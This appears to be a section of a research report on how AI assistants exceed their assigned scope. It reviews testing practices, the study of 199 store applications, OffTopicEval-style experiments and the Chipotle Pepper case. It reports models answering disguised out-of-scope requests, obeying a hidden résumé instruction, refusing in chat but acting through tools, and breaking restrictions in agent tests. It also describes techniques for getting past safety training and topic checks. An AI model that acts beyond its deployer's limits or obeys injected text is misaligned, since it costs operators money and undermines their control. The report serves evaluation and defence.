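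The same teams constrain their agents heavily, though they do not commonly test those constraints. In the survey, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Some interviewed teams let an agent read data but not change it, or gave it the same access rights as the employee using it. Teams often fixed the sequence of actions in advance for agents that deal with customers. The interviewed teams prioritized quality and correctness over security and treated security largely as a consequence of the system's design.

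Pan and colleagues recruited through their professional networks, an online course and industry events, and companies chose whether to take part. They say the results reflect leading-edge practice. Teams with weaker testing may have been less willing to talk, in which case ordinary practice would be less thorough than these figures suggest.

*Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Nahar et al., 2024), a study of product teams at Microsoft, found similar results from 26 interviews and a survey with 332 responses. According to a summary by van der Maden and colleagues, manual testing took up 76.6% of the teams' testing effort. Only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms, and another 46.5% reported choosing their measures ad hoc. The study predates Microsoft's current models, and other companies may have fewer specialists.

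van der Maden and colleagues wanted to know how teams without such resources manage. Between February and May 2025, they interviewed 19 people who worked on products built on language models, in fields including health care, law and education. Twelve began with what they called "vibe checks", trying the product informally to see whether the answers felt right. Seventeen collected feedback from users. Some participants tested only happy paths or found it hard to imagine what users would ask, and one reported that some teams launch with no evaluation at all.

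Some of this informal work does explore capability. One participant evaluated models to learn what they "can do" and what they cannot, and another used vibe checks as a guide to what to try when the next model came out. This knowledge is useful to designers, but they usually don't record it. An approval decision can't depend on it unless someone writes down what they tried and what happened.

van der Maden and colleagues observe that a general-purpose model can "unexpectedly drift into unrelated capabilities" instead of staying within a product's requirements. They give this as one reason why evaluation is difficult. Yet none of the ten evaluation practices they identify is specifically a test for such drift, although some teams did hold red-teaming sessions.

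One participant, a data scientist at a large company, had a method that could fill the gap. The team first lists outcomes that must not happen and works out the hazards that could lead to them. It then turns the necessary constraints into requirements and links every test to a requirement. If the parcel company listed "the assistant does unrelated work at our expense" as one of these outcomes, this method would lead it to add the requirement about off-topic requests that is missing from its specification.

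However, a failed test doesn't always lead to a fix. Seventeen of the 19 participants had trouble turning results into improvements, often because they couldn't tell whether the prompt, the model or the retrieved documents had caused a bad answer. One asked colleagues whether they would withdraw a product that scored badly, and nobody answered. Unless a team agrees on what result would stop a release, its test isn't an acceptance test.

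Students appear to start with similar habits. Magalhaes, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Untestable?*, analysed 99 reports by undergraduates who had worked in 21 teams to build applications on language models. The students had been formally taught software testing, including scripted and automated tests, but they most often reported exploratory testing by hand, followed by ad hoc testing with no plan. Results from a university course can't show what companies do, but they suggest that commercial deadlines aren't the only cause of informal testing.

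None of these studies reports how many teams had measured what their model could do beyond the feature's task. The researchers mainly wanted to know how teams judge quality, so a team that had tested for surplus capability may have had no reason to mention it. The studies show that such tests are not a prominent part of practice, but not how rare the tests are.

### What public test suites contain

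Researchers who read the tests themselves don't have to rely on what people choose to report. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, September 2026) reviewed 157 open-source agent projects, each with at least 100 stars (marks of approval from users) on the code-sharing site GitHub. The reviewers examined each project's code, settings, documentation and tests, and recorded what kinds of test it contained.

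| Kind of test | Projects, out of 157 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional software tests | 137 | 87.3% |
| Security or safety tests | 95 | 60.5% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks and similar | 78 | 49.7% |
| Prompt-injection, jailbreak or other adversarial tests | 8 | 5.1% |

The second row is better than the interviews might suggest. One of the projects, Browser Use, lets a model operate a web browser. Its tests check that the agent can't open forbidden sites, that adding login details to a web address doesn't get around the ban, and that the software removes passwords from what the model sees. These tests do test constraints, but only on what the agent may reach. An agent could pass them all while doing a task unrelated to its purpose.

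The low figure in the last row matters most for projects in which text from a web page or file could influence a later action. Dai and colleagues found that 97.8% of these projects had no prompt-injection or adversarial tests.

Safeguards were more common than tests of them. In 148 projects, the model could trigger commands on the host computer. Of these, 137 had some form of approval or authorisation and 103 could isolate the commands from the rest of the machine. Dai and colleagues recommend that every powerful action have a test that fails if someone removes its safeguard. Without one, a programmer could delete an approval step by mistake and all the other tests would still pass.

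Their counts record only whether a project has a kind of test, so a project with one file counts the same as a project with 1,000. They don't show whether the tests or safeguards work. The reviewers used a language model to help find relevant files and checked the results by hand. They couldn't see controls on a provider's servers or tests that a company keeps private.

A second study, *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, October 2026), measured how thoroughly ten widely used open-source agents, each with more than 10,000 stars, are tested. It focused on code that depends on the model's output, such as the code that reads a model's request to call a tool and either carries it out or rejects it. On average, the existing tests ran only 44.3% of the lines in this code and 41.2% of its branches, the alternative paths a program can take at a decision.

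A test can run a line of code without detecting a mistake in it, so Xiong and colleagues also used *mutation testing*. A tool makes small deliberate errors in the code, one at a time, and reruns the tests after each. In the parcel company's refund software, it might reverse the comparison that rejects payments above €50. At least one test should then fail. If they all pass, the tests would also miss the same mistake made by a programmer.

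The ten suites caught an average of 33.6% of these errors, ranging from 3.6% for RD-Agent, which automates data-driven research, to 70.9% for Kimi Code, a coding agent. Kimi Code's developers had built reusable stand-ins for the model and its surroundings, which made it easier to test many situations. The wide range shows that thorough testing is possible and that the average is a poor estimate for any single project.

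Xiong and colleagues then looked at a random sample of 700 decisions in this code. The tests covered every outcome for only 25.6% of them and never reached another 49.9%. Coverage was highest for the 30 decisions that enforced a policy, for example by allowing or refusing an action, but even there the tests covered every outcome for only 15.

The untested code contained faults. Xiong and colleagues built a tool that writes additional tests, and it found 122 bugs in the agents. Of these, 88 were new, and developers had confirmed 69 by publication.

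All ten projects make heavy use of mocks, as GitLab does, so the study measures how well developers test the software around a model. A project whose tests caught every deliberate error would have excellent evidence that its coded limits work, but no evidence about the capability of the model behind them. Both studies also cover only open-source projects, most of them popular with programmers, so a private test suite, such as a bank's, could be much better or much worse.

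### How teams choose a model

How teams select models helps explain why there is surplus capability to measure. According to Pan and colleagues, engineers in the interviewed teams tried the most powerful models they could get and chose between them by performance on the task. Seventeen of the 20 teams used closed models from commercial developers. Ten teams named versions of Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's o3 that were among the best available at the time. Fourteen used their models without further training.

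Cost did little to discourage teams from using top models. Many of the agents saved time for expensive staff, such as medical professionals and senior engineers, and the teams considered the cost of running the models negligible in comparison.

In the Rasch example, a team choosing between the two invented models by score would take the stronger one for an improvement of less than two percentage points on parcel cases. The team would also get far more programming ability, which nobody had asked for and the selection hadn't measured. Even a careful team can end up with surplus capability this way, because the best performer at one job is usually good at many others.

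One team sent simple subtasks to smaller models to save money, and three of the 20 teams used open models because of high volumes or rules on sharing data. A few teams kept using older models because newer ones could break their workflows.

Cost might matter more to the parcel company than to most of these teams. The company answers many short questions, and each answer saves a few minutes of a call-centre worker's time rather than a doctor's. It could reasonably choose a small, cheap model. That would probably reduce the surplus, but even a small general-purpose model can translate a letter or write a simple script.

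## What 199 published AI applications could do beyond their stated purpose

Few product teams record what their features can do outside their purpose, but anyone with access to a feature can test this. Zhang and colleagues tested 199 popular applications by giving them ordinary tasks from fields they were not made for. They found that 144 of the applications (72.36%) completed tasks from at least 15 of the study's 20 categories.

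### Capability space, downgrade and upgrade

The study calls the abilities that a developer selects from a general-purpose model the application's *capability space*, and defines it by the two conditions given earlier. In symbols, with *T* for the application's tasks, *C* for the developer's constraints, *M* for the base model and *A* for the inputs that users can give, they are:

P_M((a, t) | C) > 0, for *a* in *A* and *t* in *T*

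P_M((a, t) | C) → 0, for any *t* outside *T*

P_M is the probability that the model completes task *t* on input *a* while the constraints are in place.

An application can break either condition. The study gives the example of a cryptocurrency company that uses a language model to audit how its operators handle customers' money. In a *capability downgrade*, a dishonest operator words an action so that the model approves a theft. The task belongs to *T*, but the application returns a wrong result. In a *capability upgrade*, the operator uses the model for unrelated work at the company's expense. Formally, one application completes a task from another application's set and returns the same result the other would.

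The word "upgrade" is a little misleading, because the model is no more capable than before. The operator is using surplus capability that the constraints failed to block. A functional test could catch a downgrade, which produces a wrong answer to an in-scope request, if somebody thought to test that wording. All the functional tests still pass after an upgrade, because every in-scope answer remains correct.

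Zhang and colleagues tested the 199 applications only on tasks beyond their purpose, and measured downgrade on six small open models instead. They wrote 2,790 pairs of requests, with misleading text in one request of each pair. In one, a résumé contained a hidden instruction to call the candidate the most qualified so far. The misleading text led to wrong answers in 24% of cases for the best model and 36% for the worst.

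### How the study tested for upgrades

The researchers first catalogued 807,207 applications from 2024 on four platforms: OpenAI's GPTs, ByteDance's Coze, Baidu's AgentBuilder, and Poe, which offers models from many developers. They used a language model to sort the applications by description into 20 categories, such as Law, Weather, and Developer & Code. Three volunteers checked the labels of 200 randomly chosen applications and accepted 96% of them.

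Each application received exactly one category. This simplifies the counting, but it makes an application intended for many kinds of work indistinguishable from a recipe helper with no limits. The researchers set their threshold at 15 categories because some categories overlap. For example, a request about a novel could belong to Books or to Education & Learning.

The test tasks came from three places:

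- Many applications greet users with a few suggested questions. The researchers collected these and kept five for each category.
- They described five applications from each category to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and asked it for tasks beyond each application's purpose, such as a coding task for a weather app. They again kept five per category.
- They wrote ten general questions, such as how many seasons there are in a year.

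They then took the 50 most popular applications on each platform, which together accounted for at least 46% of user activity there. One had disappeared by the time of the test, leaving 199. They gave each application the general questions, along with tasks from categories other than its own.

GPT-4o also judged every answer, recording whether the application had addressed the question, whether it had refused, and how accurate the answer was on a scale from 0 to 10. Three volunteers reviewed 300 of its decisions and agreed with 283 (94.33%). Most of the 17 errors arose because the judge could read only text, so it sometimes accepted a description of a picture as the picture itself. Such errors would mostly affect the Image & Video category, so they could raise an application's total from 14 categories to 15 but could not explain a rise from three to 15.

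The paper does not state how many tasks in a category an application had to complete for the category to count. If one was enough, an application could be credited with 15 categories while refusing most of the researchers' requests.

### What the applications completed

| Platform | Applications catalogued | Applications tested | Answered general questions | Completed tasks from at least 15 categories |
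|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTs | 576,952 | 50 | 50 | 49 |
| Coze | 187,115 | 50 | 46 | 35 |
| AgentBuilder | 22,638 | 49 | 42 | 33 or 27 |
| Poe | 20,502 | 50 | 34 | 27 or 33 |
| Total | 807,207 | 199 | 172 | 144 |

The paper's text and results table differ on which of the last two platforms had 33 applications and which had 27, but the total is 144 either way. The overall share of 72.36% combines platform shares that range from just over half on one platform to 98% on GPTs. It also gives each platform about the same weight, although GPTs supplied 71% of the catalogue.

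The remaining 55 applications may also have gone beyond their purpose. Under the formal definition, completing a single task outside *T* breaks the second condition, but an application that handled 14 categories still counts as unaffected. Even if an application's own category is one of the 15, each of the 144 handled tasks in at least 14 other categories.

The study's abstract gives a larger figure, 178 applications (89.45%), from separate tests in which the researchers asked for malicious content, mostly in wordings designed to get around a model's safety training. They counted every application that complied at least once. These tests mainly measure how well an application resists attack. Even perfect safety training would not make a model refuse French homework, so 144 is the relevant count for whether applications keep to their tasks. Zhang and colleagues reported the two figures separately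 when they presented the work at a security conference in San Diego in February 2026.

Whoever runs an AI application usually pays for the model by use, as the parcel company does, so when someone uses a weather app to explain a contract, the app's operator pays for the explanation. Some people deliberately seek out such access. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies 513 open-source projects that take the free model access in AI products and supply it to other software.

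### What developers wrote in their prompts

Baidu's AgentBuilder lets developers publish their system prompts, and Zhang and colleagues analysed 11,176 of them. They used a language model to count the sentences that described what each application could do and those that limited it. About 4,850 of the prompts (43.41%) contained no limits. One of these described only a travel guide assistant that gives practical advice in a warm, friendly tone.

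The share of prompts without a rule about *scope* is probably higher, because the study counts a prompt as having a constraint even if nothing in it limits what customers can ask for. One of the study's worked examples is a prompt for a booking centre that sells cruises on the Yangtze. The one limit the language model found in it was that the assistant should tell customers when tickets are sold out and suggest alternatives. That rule doesn't cover a customer who wants a Python script.

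The researchers also rated the firmness of every limit in a prompt from 1 to 5 and added the ratings to score how strongly the prompt was constrained. Nearly 20% of the prompts with limits scored below 60 on a scale adjusted to 0–100. But adding the ratings favors prompts with many limits. For example, one firm sentence telling the parcel company's assistant to decline everything unrelated to deliveries would score lower than six polite rules about refunds.

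Of the AgentBuilder applications whose settings were public, 65.89% had no plug-ins, documents or fixed workflow. Any limits their developers had set were in the prompt.

Platform advice may contribute to the lack of limits. OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs* recommends positive, concrete instructions over long lists of prohibitions where possible, but it also tells developers to describe what the application should avoid. A developer who follows only the first recommendation will describe the application's job well without restricting it to that job.

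Most of the popular applications' prompts were private, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the 144 had weaker prompts than the other 55. Instead, they ran a small experiment with two published prompts, one without restrictions and one they considered well designed. They revised the first along the lines of the second, adding explicit constraints. On each platform, they then built one application from the unrestricted prompt and another from the revised version. They repeated the procedure five times.

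In one trial on AgentBuilder, the original application completed 15 of 21 types of out-of-scope task (the 20 categories plus general questions), and the revised one completed 3. That 80% reduction was the largest. The smallest was 5.3%, equivalent to going from 19 types to 18. The same constraints worked much less well on Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model on Poe, than on Baidu's own model on AgentBuilder.

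The revision could have changed more than the constraints, because the researchers imitated the good prompt's overall design. The models also ran on different platforms, which may account for some of the differences between them. Still, an extra paragraph in a prompt takes almost no effort to add, and in the best case it removed most of the out-of-scope work. An integrator can't assume the same result. If the parcel company copied a system prompt that had worked well on another model, it would have to test the prompt again on the model it uses.

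### What kept some applications to their task

The 27 applications that failed the general questions also rarely completed tasks from other categories. Zhang and colleagues looked at why and found three kinds of limit.

Some applications had a fixed workflow, such as one on Coze that gave a ten-question IQ test whose questions users had to answer in order. Others accepted or produced only one format. An application on Poe answered every message with a picture, even a question about how many seasons there are. Like an old web form, these applications strongly resisted out-of-scope requests. However, an application that produces only pictures may still let users request pictures of anything.

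The third kind was a topic check, in which the application answers only if the message concerns its subject. One application on Coze required every question to involve road trips. Its check worked in the test, but other applications with topic checks completed tasks from unrelated categories. The researchers attribute this to how the check works: the model itself classifies messages as on or off topic, and users can phrase a request in many ways to get past it. For example, someone could ask the road-trip assistant to translate a tenancy agreement for a flat they will stay in along the route.

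The paper gives examples of each kind of limit but reports no success rates, so it doesn't show how much better a fixed workflow is than a topic check. The explanation fits the earlier distinction between constraints that depend on the model's behaviour and those that don't.

### Tools that nobody needed

Some of the extra breadth came from tools. On AgentBuilder, 258 applications included a plug-in for Baidu's maps. The researchers read each application's name and description and judged that 117 (45.35%) had no use for the plug-in, including one that offered divorce counselling. AgentBuilder had added it by default, and the developers had probably forgotten to remove it.

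The default tools on GPTs were far more common. *GPTs Window Shopping* (Zhao, Ikram and Kaafar, 2024) examined 334,348 GPTs from the platform's first months. Web browsing was enabled in 93.58% of them and image generation in 87.09%, although only 1.39% belonged to the store's category for making images. Of the 8,288 GPTs for programming, 6,092 could generate images, and it seems unlikely that nearly three-quarters of those developers wanted that feature.

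These tools affected the results on image and weather tasks, where applications on GPTs did much better than those on other platforms. On Coze and AgentBuilder, where the base models could not produce images, no application outside the image category completed an image task. Only three applications on Coze and 14 on AgentBuilder could handle weather tasks, which require current information.

The count of categories depends only on completed tasks, and the judge recorded refusals separately. An application may therefore have a low count either because its developer constrained it well or because it lacked the ability to do more. An integrator who gets a low count should find out which reason applies, because the next model or a new plug-in could supply the missing ability.

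Unneeded tools are also easier to remove than unneeded knowledge. A developer can't delete a model's knowledge of French, but can switch off its image generator, and users then can't turn it back on with a prompt.

### Many easy tasks

An application's capability level depends on both the variety and the difficulty of the tasks it can do, but a count of categories measures only variety. Most of the test tasks were easy. They included the kind of question an application suggests to new users, and no category had tasks that got harder until the application failed.

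The ceiling effect also appears here, outside the application's purpose. Suppose the parcel company tried the study's tasks on two versions of its assistant, one using the weaker model from the Rasch example and the other using the stronger one. Without constraints, both would probably reach 20 categories. The company would know that its assistant writes code, but not whether it can find a subtle bug in a large program. The number of categories gives a minimum for surplus capability. To measure the level, an integrator has to add harder tasks and remove the constraints while testing, so that a refusal doesn't hide an ability.

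Easy tasks, however, work well for finding missing constraints. If a road-trip assistant declines a hard programming problem, the tester can't be sure whether it was restricted from answering or unable to. Inability is an unlikely explanation if it declines to say how many seasons there are.

### From application stores to company products

All 199 applications came from public stores, where one person can publish thousands of applications. One developer on GPTs had created 8,530. Zhang and colleagues could not test companies' internal systems, but they argue that any application built the same way will face similar risks.

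The same mechanism applies to company products, because a model brings the same abilities into a bank's product as into a hobbyist's. But the rate could well be lower than 72% for companies. The parcel company can write its own software around the model, limit what its tools do and replace free text with buttons, and a company with customer data to protect has more reason to do so. The study tested only the most popular applications in each store, and most of those could still be used beyond their stated purpose. Its data can't show how much lower the rate would be for companies.

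The platforms have also changed since the 2024 catalogue. In February 2026, OpenAI removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*, a GPT whose model is removed automatically switches to a similar current one, so a GPT from the study may now run on a model that its developer never tested. OpenAI plans to retire custom GPTs, with a standard date of December 11, 2026, and move their developers to plug-ins that bundle instructions, files and connected apps. It classes API-based assistants on companies' own websites as a separate product.

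If somebody repeated the study today, the share could be higher or lower. Newer models can complete more of the tasks, which would raise it. But where developers wrote a rule limiting the application's scope, newer models may also follow that rule more closely, which would lower it.

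## Experiments on whether assistants stay within their assigned task

Most of the 199 published applications had private prompts, so outsiders could not tell whether a model ignored its limits or was never given any. Experimenters avoid this problem by writing the prompts themselves. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) wrote system prompts for 21 simulated assistants, including instructions on what to decline, and tested them on 20 open-weight models. Some models accepted almost every in-scope question but also answered most of the questions they should have declined.

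One of the assistants, BankHelper, handles account balances, card activation and general banking questions. Its long prompt contains lists of permitted and forbidden behaviour, sample replies, and a fixed sentence for declining requests outside its scope.

Each assistant received three sets of questions:

- **In-scope questions.** ChatGPT wrote 50 for each assistant, and three people checked that they belonged to its job.
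- **Plain out-of-scope questions.** These were 3,351 short multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions on subjects such as astronomy, law and chemistry. Every assistant got the same ones.
- **Disguised out-of-scope questions.** A language model reworded the exam questions for each assistant so that they looked like part of its work. The underlying question stayed the same, and a person could still easily see that it didn't belong.

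A small model selected the exam questions by comparing each one with a single randomly chosen assistant, so a few may fall within another assistant's field. This could make the refusal rates slightly too low, but it can't explain large differences between models that answered the same questions. Lei and colleagues also ran the test in Chinese and Hindi. The figures below are for English unless stated otherwise.

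### A score that counts both kinds of mistake

An assistant can fail by answering too much or by refusing too much. Lei and colleagues combine the two in a score they call operational safety. Let *A* be the percentage of in-scope questions that the assistant accepts, and let *R* be the average of its refusal rates for plain and disguised out-of-scope questions. The score is the harmonic mean of *A* and *R*:

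Score = 2*AR* / (*A* + *R*)

Qwen-3 235B, an Alibaba model with 235 billion parameters, accepted 99.05% of in-scope questions. It refused 99.32% of the plain out-of-scope questions and 28.70% of the disguised ones.

R = (99.32 + 28.70) / 2 = 64.01

Score = (2 × 99.05 × 64.01) / (99.05 + 64.01) = 77.77

An ordinary average of *A* and *R* would be 81.53. The harmonic mean is lower because it lies closer to the smaller number. An assistant that answers everything has an *A* of 100 and an *R* of 0, so it scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50. An assistant that refuses everything also scores 0.

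The score does not show that Qwen-3 235B refused 99.32% of the plain questions but fewer than a third of the disguised ones. A company whose customers seldom disguise their requests would care more about the rate for plain questions.

### The models that accepted the most

The paper's main table compares 12 models. Six accepted at least 95% of in-scope questions, the pass mark the parcel company set for its own tests. Those six appear below with Mistral 24B, which had the highest overall score of the 12.

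| Model | Accepted in-scope | Refused plain out-of-scope | Refused disguised out-of-scope | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.62% | 69.73% | 4.21% | 53.93 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 99.52% | 25.47% | 1.62% | 23.84 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.32% | 80.42% | 35.82% | 73.33 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.05% | 99.32% | 28.70% | 77.77 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 98.48% | 56.67% | 35.17% | 62.63 |
| Phi-4 15B | 95.14% | 83.74% | 27.75% | 70.30 |
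| Mistral 24B | 73.14% | 99.91% | 76.44% | 79.96 |

A test of in-scope acceptance alone would rank the two Llama models first and second, but by overall score they come eighth and last. Llama-3.1 8B answered about three-quarters of the plain exam questions despite instructions in its prompt to decline them. A company that required 95% acceptance would reject Mistral 24B and approve all six models at the top of the table, whose refusal rates for plain out-of-scope questions range from 25% to 99%.

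Lei and colleagues counted only whether the model refused a question, not whether it answered correctly. The parcel company's testers check correctness, such as whether the right parcel is on Thursday's round. A test of correct answers might rank these models differently, but even strictly graded in-scope questions would not have revealed that Llama-3.1 8B also answers questions about astronomy.

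The same model, Llama-3.1 8B, did much better in one test in *PVDetector* (2026), a study of attacks on single-purpose assistants. It accepted 99.6% of in-scope questions and refused 99% of questions from MMLU. The assistants and prompts were different, and the model had to begin every reply by marking whether it would answer. Integrators therefore can't look up a refusal rate by the model's name and have to measure it with their own prompt and reply format.

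### Refusing too much

Mistral 24B refused more than a quarter of the questions it was supposed to answer. At that rate, the parcel company's assistant would refuse about 27 of its 100 acceptance cases. In Hindi, Mistral 24B accepted only 49% of in-scope questions, so a company that serves customers in several languages should test its assistant in each language.

A model that refuses more often isn't always better at distinguishing in-scope questions from out-of-scope ones. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, refused 33% of in-scope questions and 35% of plain out-of-scope ones.

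Functional tests catch excessive refusal, because a refused delivery question fails its test case. A team that relies on these tests has a reason to make its assistant more willing to answer whenever a case fails, but no test will fail if the assistant becomes too willing.

Qwen-3 8B has an optional reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem before replying. With this mode on, it accepted 98.30% of in-scope questions, up from 87.52%, but refused only 47.69% of plain out-of-scope questions, down from 98.96%. A functional test would probably count this change as an improvement.

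Reasoning itself may not cause the lower scores. All five Qwen models with a switchable reasoning mode scored lower with it on, but two reasoning models that Alibaba released separately scored much higher than their non-reasoning counterparts. One of them, Qwen-3 30B, scored 88.64, compared with 65.10 for the non-reasoning version.

### Prompts, reminders and training

Lei and colleagues also divided the system prompts into eight sections and added them one at a time. Llama-3.3 70B refused 18% of plain out-of-scope questions with only the first section, 85% with six sections, and 71% with all eight. It accepted between 96% and 99.5% of in-scope questions throughout. If somebody at the parcel company deleted most of the system prompt, the results of the redelivery tests might barely change.

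Adding a short reminder after the user's message often helped. One version told the model to set the message aside and focus on its system prompt before deciding whether to answer. This version raised Llama-3.3 70B's score from 54 to 95, mainly because the model refused 85% of disguised questions instead of 4%. It still accepted 98% of in-scope questions.

The same reminder made Gemma-3 27B, a Google model, refuse far too many in-scope requests. Its acceptance rate for them fell from 74% to 37%, and its overall score fell by about 13 points. Mistral 24B gained about eight points in English, but in Chinese its in-scope acceptance rate fell from 75% to 30%. The other reminder, which had the model first restate the question in its simplest form, produced smaller gains for most models and also lowered Gemma's score.

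Further training was less successful. After Lei and colleagues trained Qwen-3 4B on 2,000 examples of in-scope and out-of-scope questions with suitable replies, it accepted 99.71% of in-scope test questions but refused only 2.91% of plain out-of-scope ones, down from 59.57% before.

Earlier conversation can also affect whether an assistant refuses off-task questions. As a human-resources assistant, Llama-3.3 70B refused 99.6% of plain exam questions when they came first, but only 53% immediately after it had answered a disguised one. Gemma-3 27B showed no such drop on plain questions. Single-message test cases would miss this effect.

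### Commercial models

Six closed models, which customers can use but not download, took the same test. The larger models come first in the table.

| Model | Accepted in-scope | Refused plain out-of-scope | Refused disguised out-of-scope | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.81% | 95.14% | 95.24% | 97.45 |
| GPT-5 | 99.05% | 98.38% | 63.35% | 89.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.76% | 99.90% | 99.19% | 97.09 |
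| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.90% | 7.90% | 77.96% | 60.05 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.76% | 97.62% | 92.68% | 77.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.67% | 98.86% | 37.32% | 79.90 |

Of these six models, Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest in-scope acceptance and the lowest score. It answered 92% of the plain exam questions but, strangely, refused far more of the disguised ones, perhaps because the disguise looked suspicious. Claude Opus 4.1 accepted almost the same share of in-scope questions and had the best score, so an assistant can be helpful within its task and still decline other work. A company therefore couldn't distinguish these two models by in-scope acceptance.

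In each of the three families, the smaller and cheaper model scored lower. A company that picks a small model to save money may therefore get one that is worse at keeping to its task.

The reminders raised GPT-5's score by about three points. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, restating the question raised the score by nearly four points, while the reminder about the system prompt lowered it by more than eight. With further rewording, Lei and colleagues got even the high-scoring GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to answer a coding question outside the assistant's scope.

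### Newer models and complete products

Newer models have since replaced all of these. The later experiments don't repeat the OffTopicEval test on them, but several ask closely related questions.

Assistants generally follow clear written rules when users make plain requests that would break them. In *Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (2025), six models received requests that broke a company's own rules. Between 38% and 65% of replies violated the rules when they were left out of the prompt, and between 1% and 12% did when they were included. A standard content filter is no substitute for such rules. It would have flagged at most 0.4% of the replies, because the requests were harmless by ordinary standards.

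Requests that mix permitted and forbidden elements are harder. In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) wrote rules for 30 invented companies and built chatbots for them on nine models. One rule might let a chatbot describe the company's products while another prohibits personal medical advice. If a customer with diabetes asks what to order for lunch, the chatbot should describe the dishes without giving medical advice.

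When a question involved only one rule, five of the nine models made mistakes in 2% to 4% of cases. When the same rules applied together, error rates across the nine ranged from 16% for GPT-5.5 to 49% for the worst model. Some chatbots gave away forbidden content, and others withheld permitted content. Liu and colleagues designed the questions to expose such failures, so everyday error rates would probably be lower. But the automatic grader missed about 30% of the errors that people found.

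Mixed requests are also common in practice. Liu and colleagues had people label 1,000 real exchanges with deployed chatbots, and 47.6% involved more than one rule. A parcel customer might similarly ask the assistant to rebook a delivery and translate the sender's letter in the same message.

Liu and colleagues then put 30 questions to each of three live city chatbots, in Tampa, Denver and Seabrook. These are complete products, with any safeguards their operators have installed. The chatbots handled 44 of the 90 questions incorrectly.

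In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), a specialised drug-discovery agent seldom recognised when a question concerned a class of molecules outside its scope. A language model that graded its replies still rated them clear and relevant, so an acceptance test based on those two qualities would have passed them.

Companies can add a separate filter for off-topic messages, but they need to evaluate it carefully. In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) tested four such filters at JPMorgan Chase on 200 real messages to a finance chatbot, 46 of them off-topic. The filters classified between 72% and 77% of the messages correctly, but a filter that let every message through would also be right 77% of the time. On a measure that gives equal weight to on-topic and off-topic messages, the filter trained for this chatbot scored highest, at 0.66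 out of 1. GPT-5.2, working from a written prompt, scored 0.45.

Sometimes the main problem is that nobody stated the scope. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested three complete coding products in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. When the request stated what the agent could modify, none of the products attempted an out-of-scope change in 384 reruns.

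Written rules are less dependable in other settings. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), adding the company's policy to the prompt reduced violations from 95% to 41% of risky cases. With the policy in the prompt, the violation rate was still 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 85% for GPT-5.4 nano.

The problem of assistants going beyond their assigned task has narrowed for plain requests that a clear rule forbids. It persists when a request mixes permitted and forbidden work, and models still differ widely.

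### How much an off-topic answer matters

Most exam questions are harmless, so answering one is only indirect evidence of risk. Lei and colleagues argue that an assistant has lost control if it answers a forbidden but harmless question, and that it may also fail when more is at stake. That is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it. A delivery assistant could explain photosynthesis and still never reveal a stranger's address, especially if the lookup tool enforces that limit.

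How much an off-topic answer matters also depends on the product. For the parcel company, help with French homework mostly costs money. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of an assistant on a clinical research platform that should only answer questions about the software. If a user asks it for a diagnosis, even a correct answer could breach regulations or professional rules.

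Refusals in chat can also give false reassurance about an assistant with tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) reports that models refused unsafe requests in text but carried them out when they could call a tool. In some cases, they carried out as many as 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. The parcel company would have to check what its assistant does with the refund tool as well as what it writes.

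### Refusal and inability

A refusal is evidence that a model is constrained, but it is not much evidence of what the model can do. As an assistant, Mistral 24B refused 99.91% of the plain exam questions. When Lei and colleagues tested its knowledge on MMLU, it answered 80.8% of the original questions correctly. Someone who saw only the refusals might conclude that the model knew nothing about astronomy or law.

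Conversely, a weak model can be mistaken for a well-behaved one. In *ScopeBench*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 30 simulated security assignments that an agent could complete only by breaking a restriction. They ran each assignment several times without the restriction, to measure capability, and several times with it, to see whether the agent complied.

The model that complied most often, in 87% of restricted runs, was one of the two least capable, completing only 12% of the unrestricted assignments. It may have complied partly because it couldn't get far enough to reach the boundary. Among the stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 81% of the unrestricted assignments and complied in 70% of the restricted runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 71% and complied in 34%. The restricted runs put unusual pressure on the agents because they offered no permitted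 way to succeed, so violations should be less common in ordinary work.

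## Case reports of assistants that did work outside their purpose

Most of the cases below came about by accident. A customer typed something odd into a company's chat box and posted the reply, and the company had to respond in public. These reports are less systematic than the experiments, in which researchers chose the questions and counted the answers. But many concern well-known companies, which the study of 199 store applications could not cover.

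A case is evidence of surplus capability only if the request fell outside the assistant's purpose and the assistant did the work anyway. Journalists often list such cases alongside other failures, such as a chatbot swearing at a customer or misquoting a fare, some of which an ordinary functional test could have caught.

### Chipotle's Pepper

The American burrito chain Chipotle introduced its chatbot Pepper on Facebook Messenger in June 2020. Marketing Dive reported at the time that Pepper asked for the customer's location, found the nearest restaurant and took the order step by step. It also handled payment and the loyalty programme login. Pepper later handled customer service, and TechTarget reports that customers could use it to file complaints.

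In March 2026, people began posting that Pepper would also write computer code. CX Foundation's *Chipotle's Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) traces one example to a LinkedIn post by Nishant Hooda, the chief executive of Docket, which sells tools for testing AI agents. The article reports that by March 24 Chipotle had stopped customers from drawing Pepper into irrelevant conversations.

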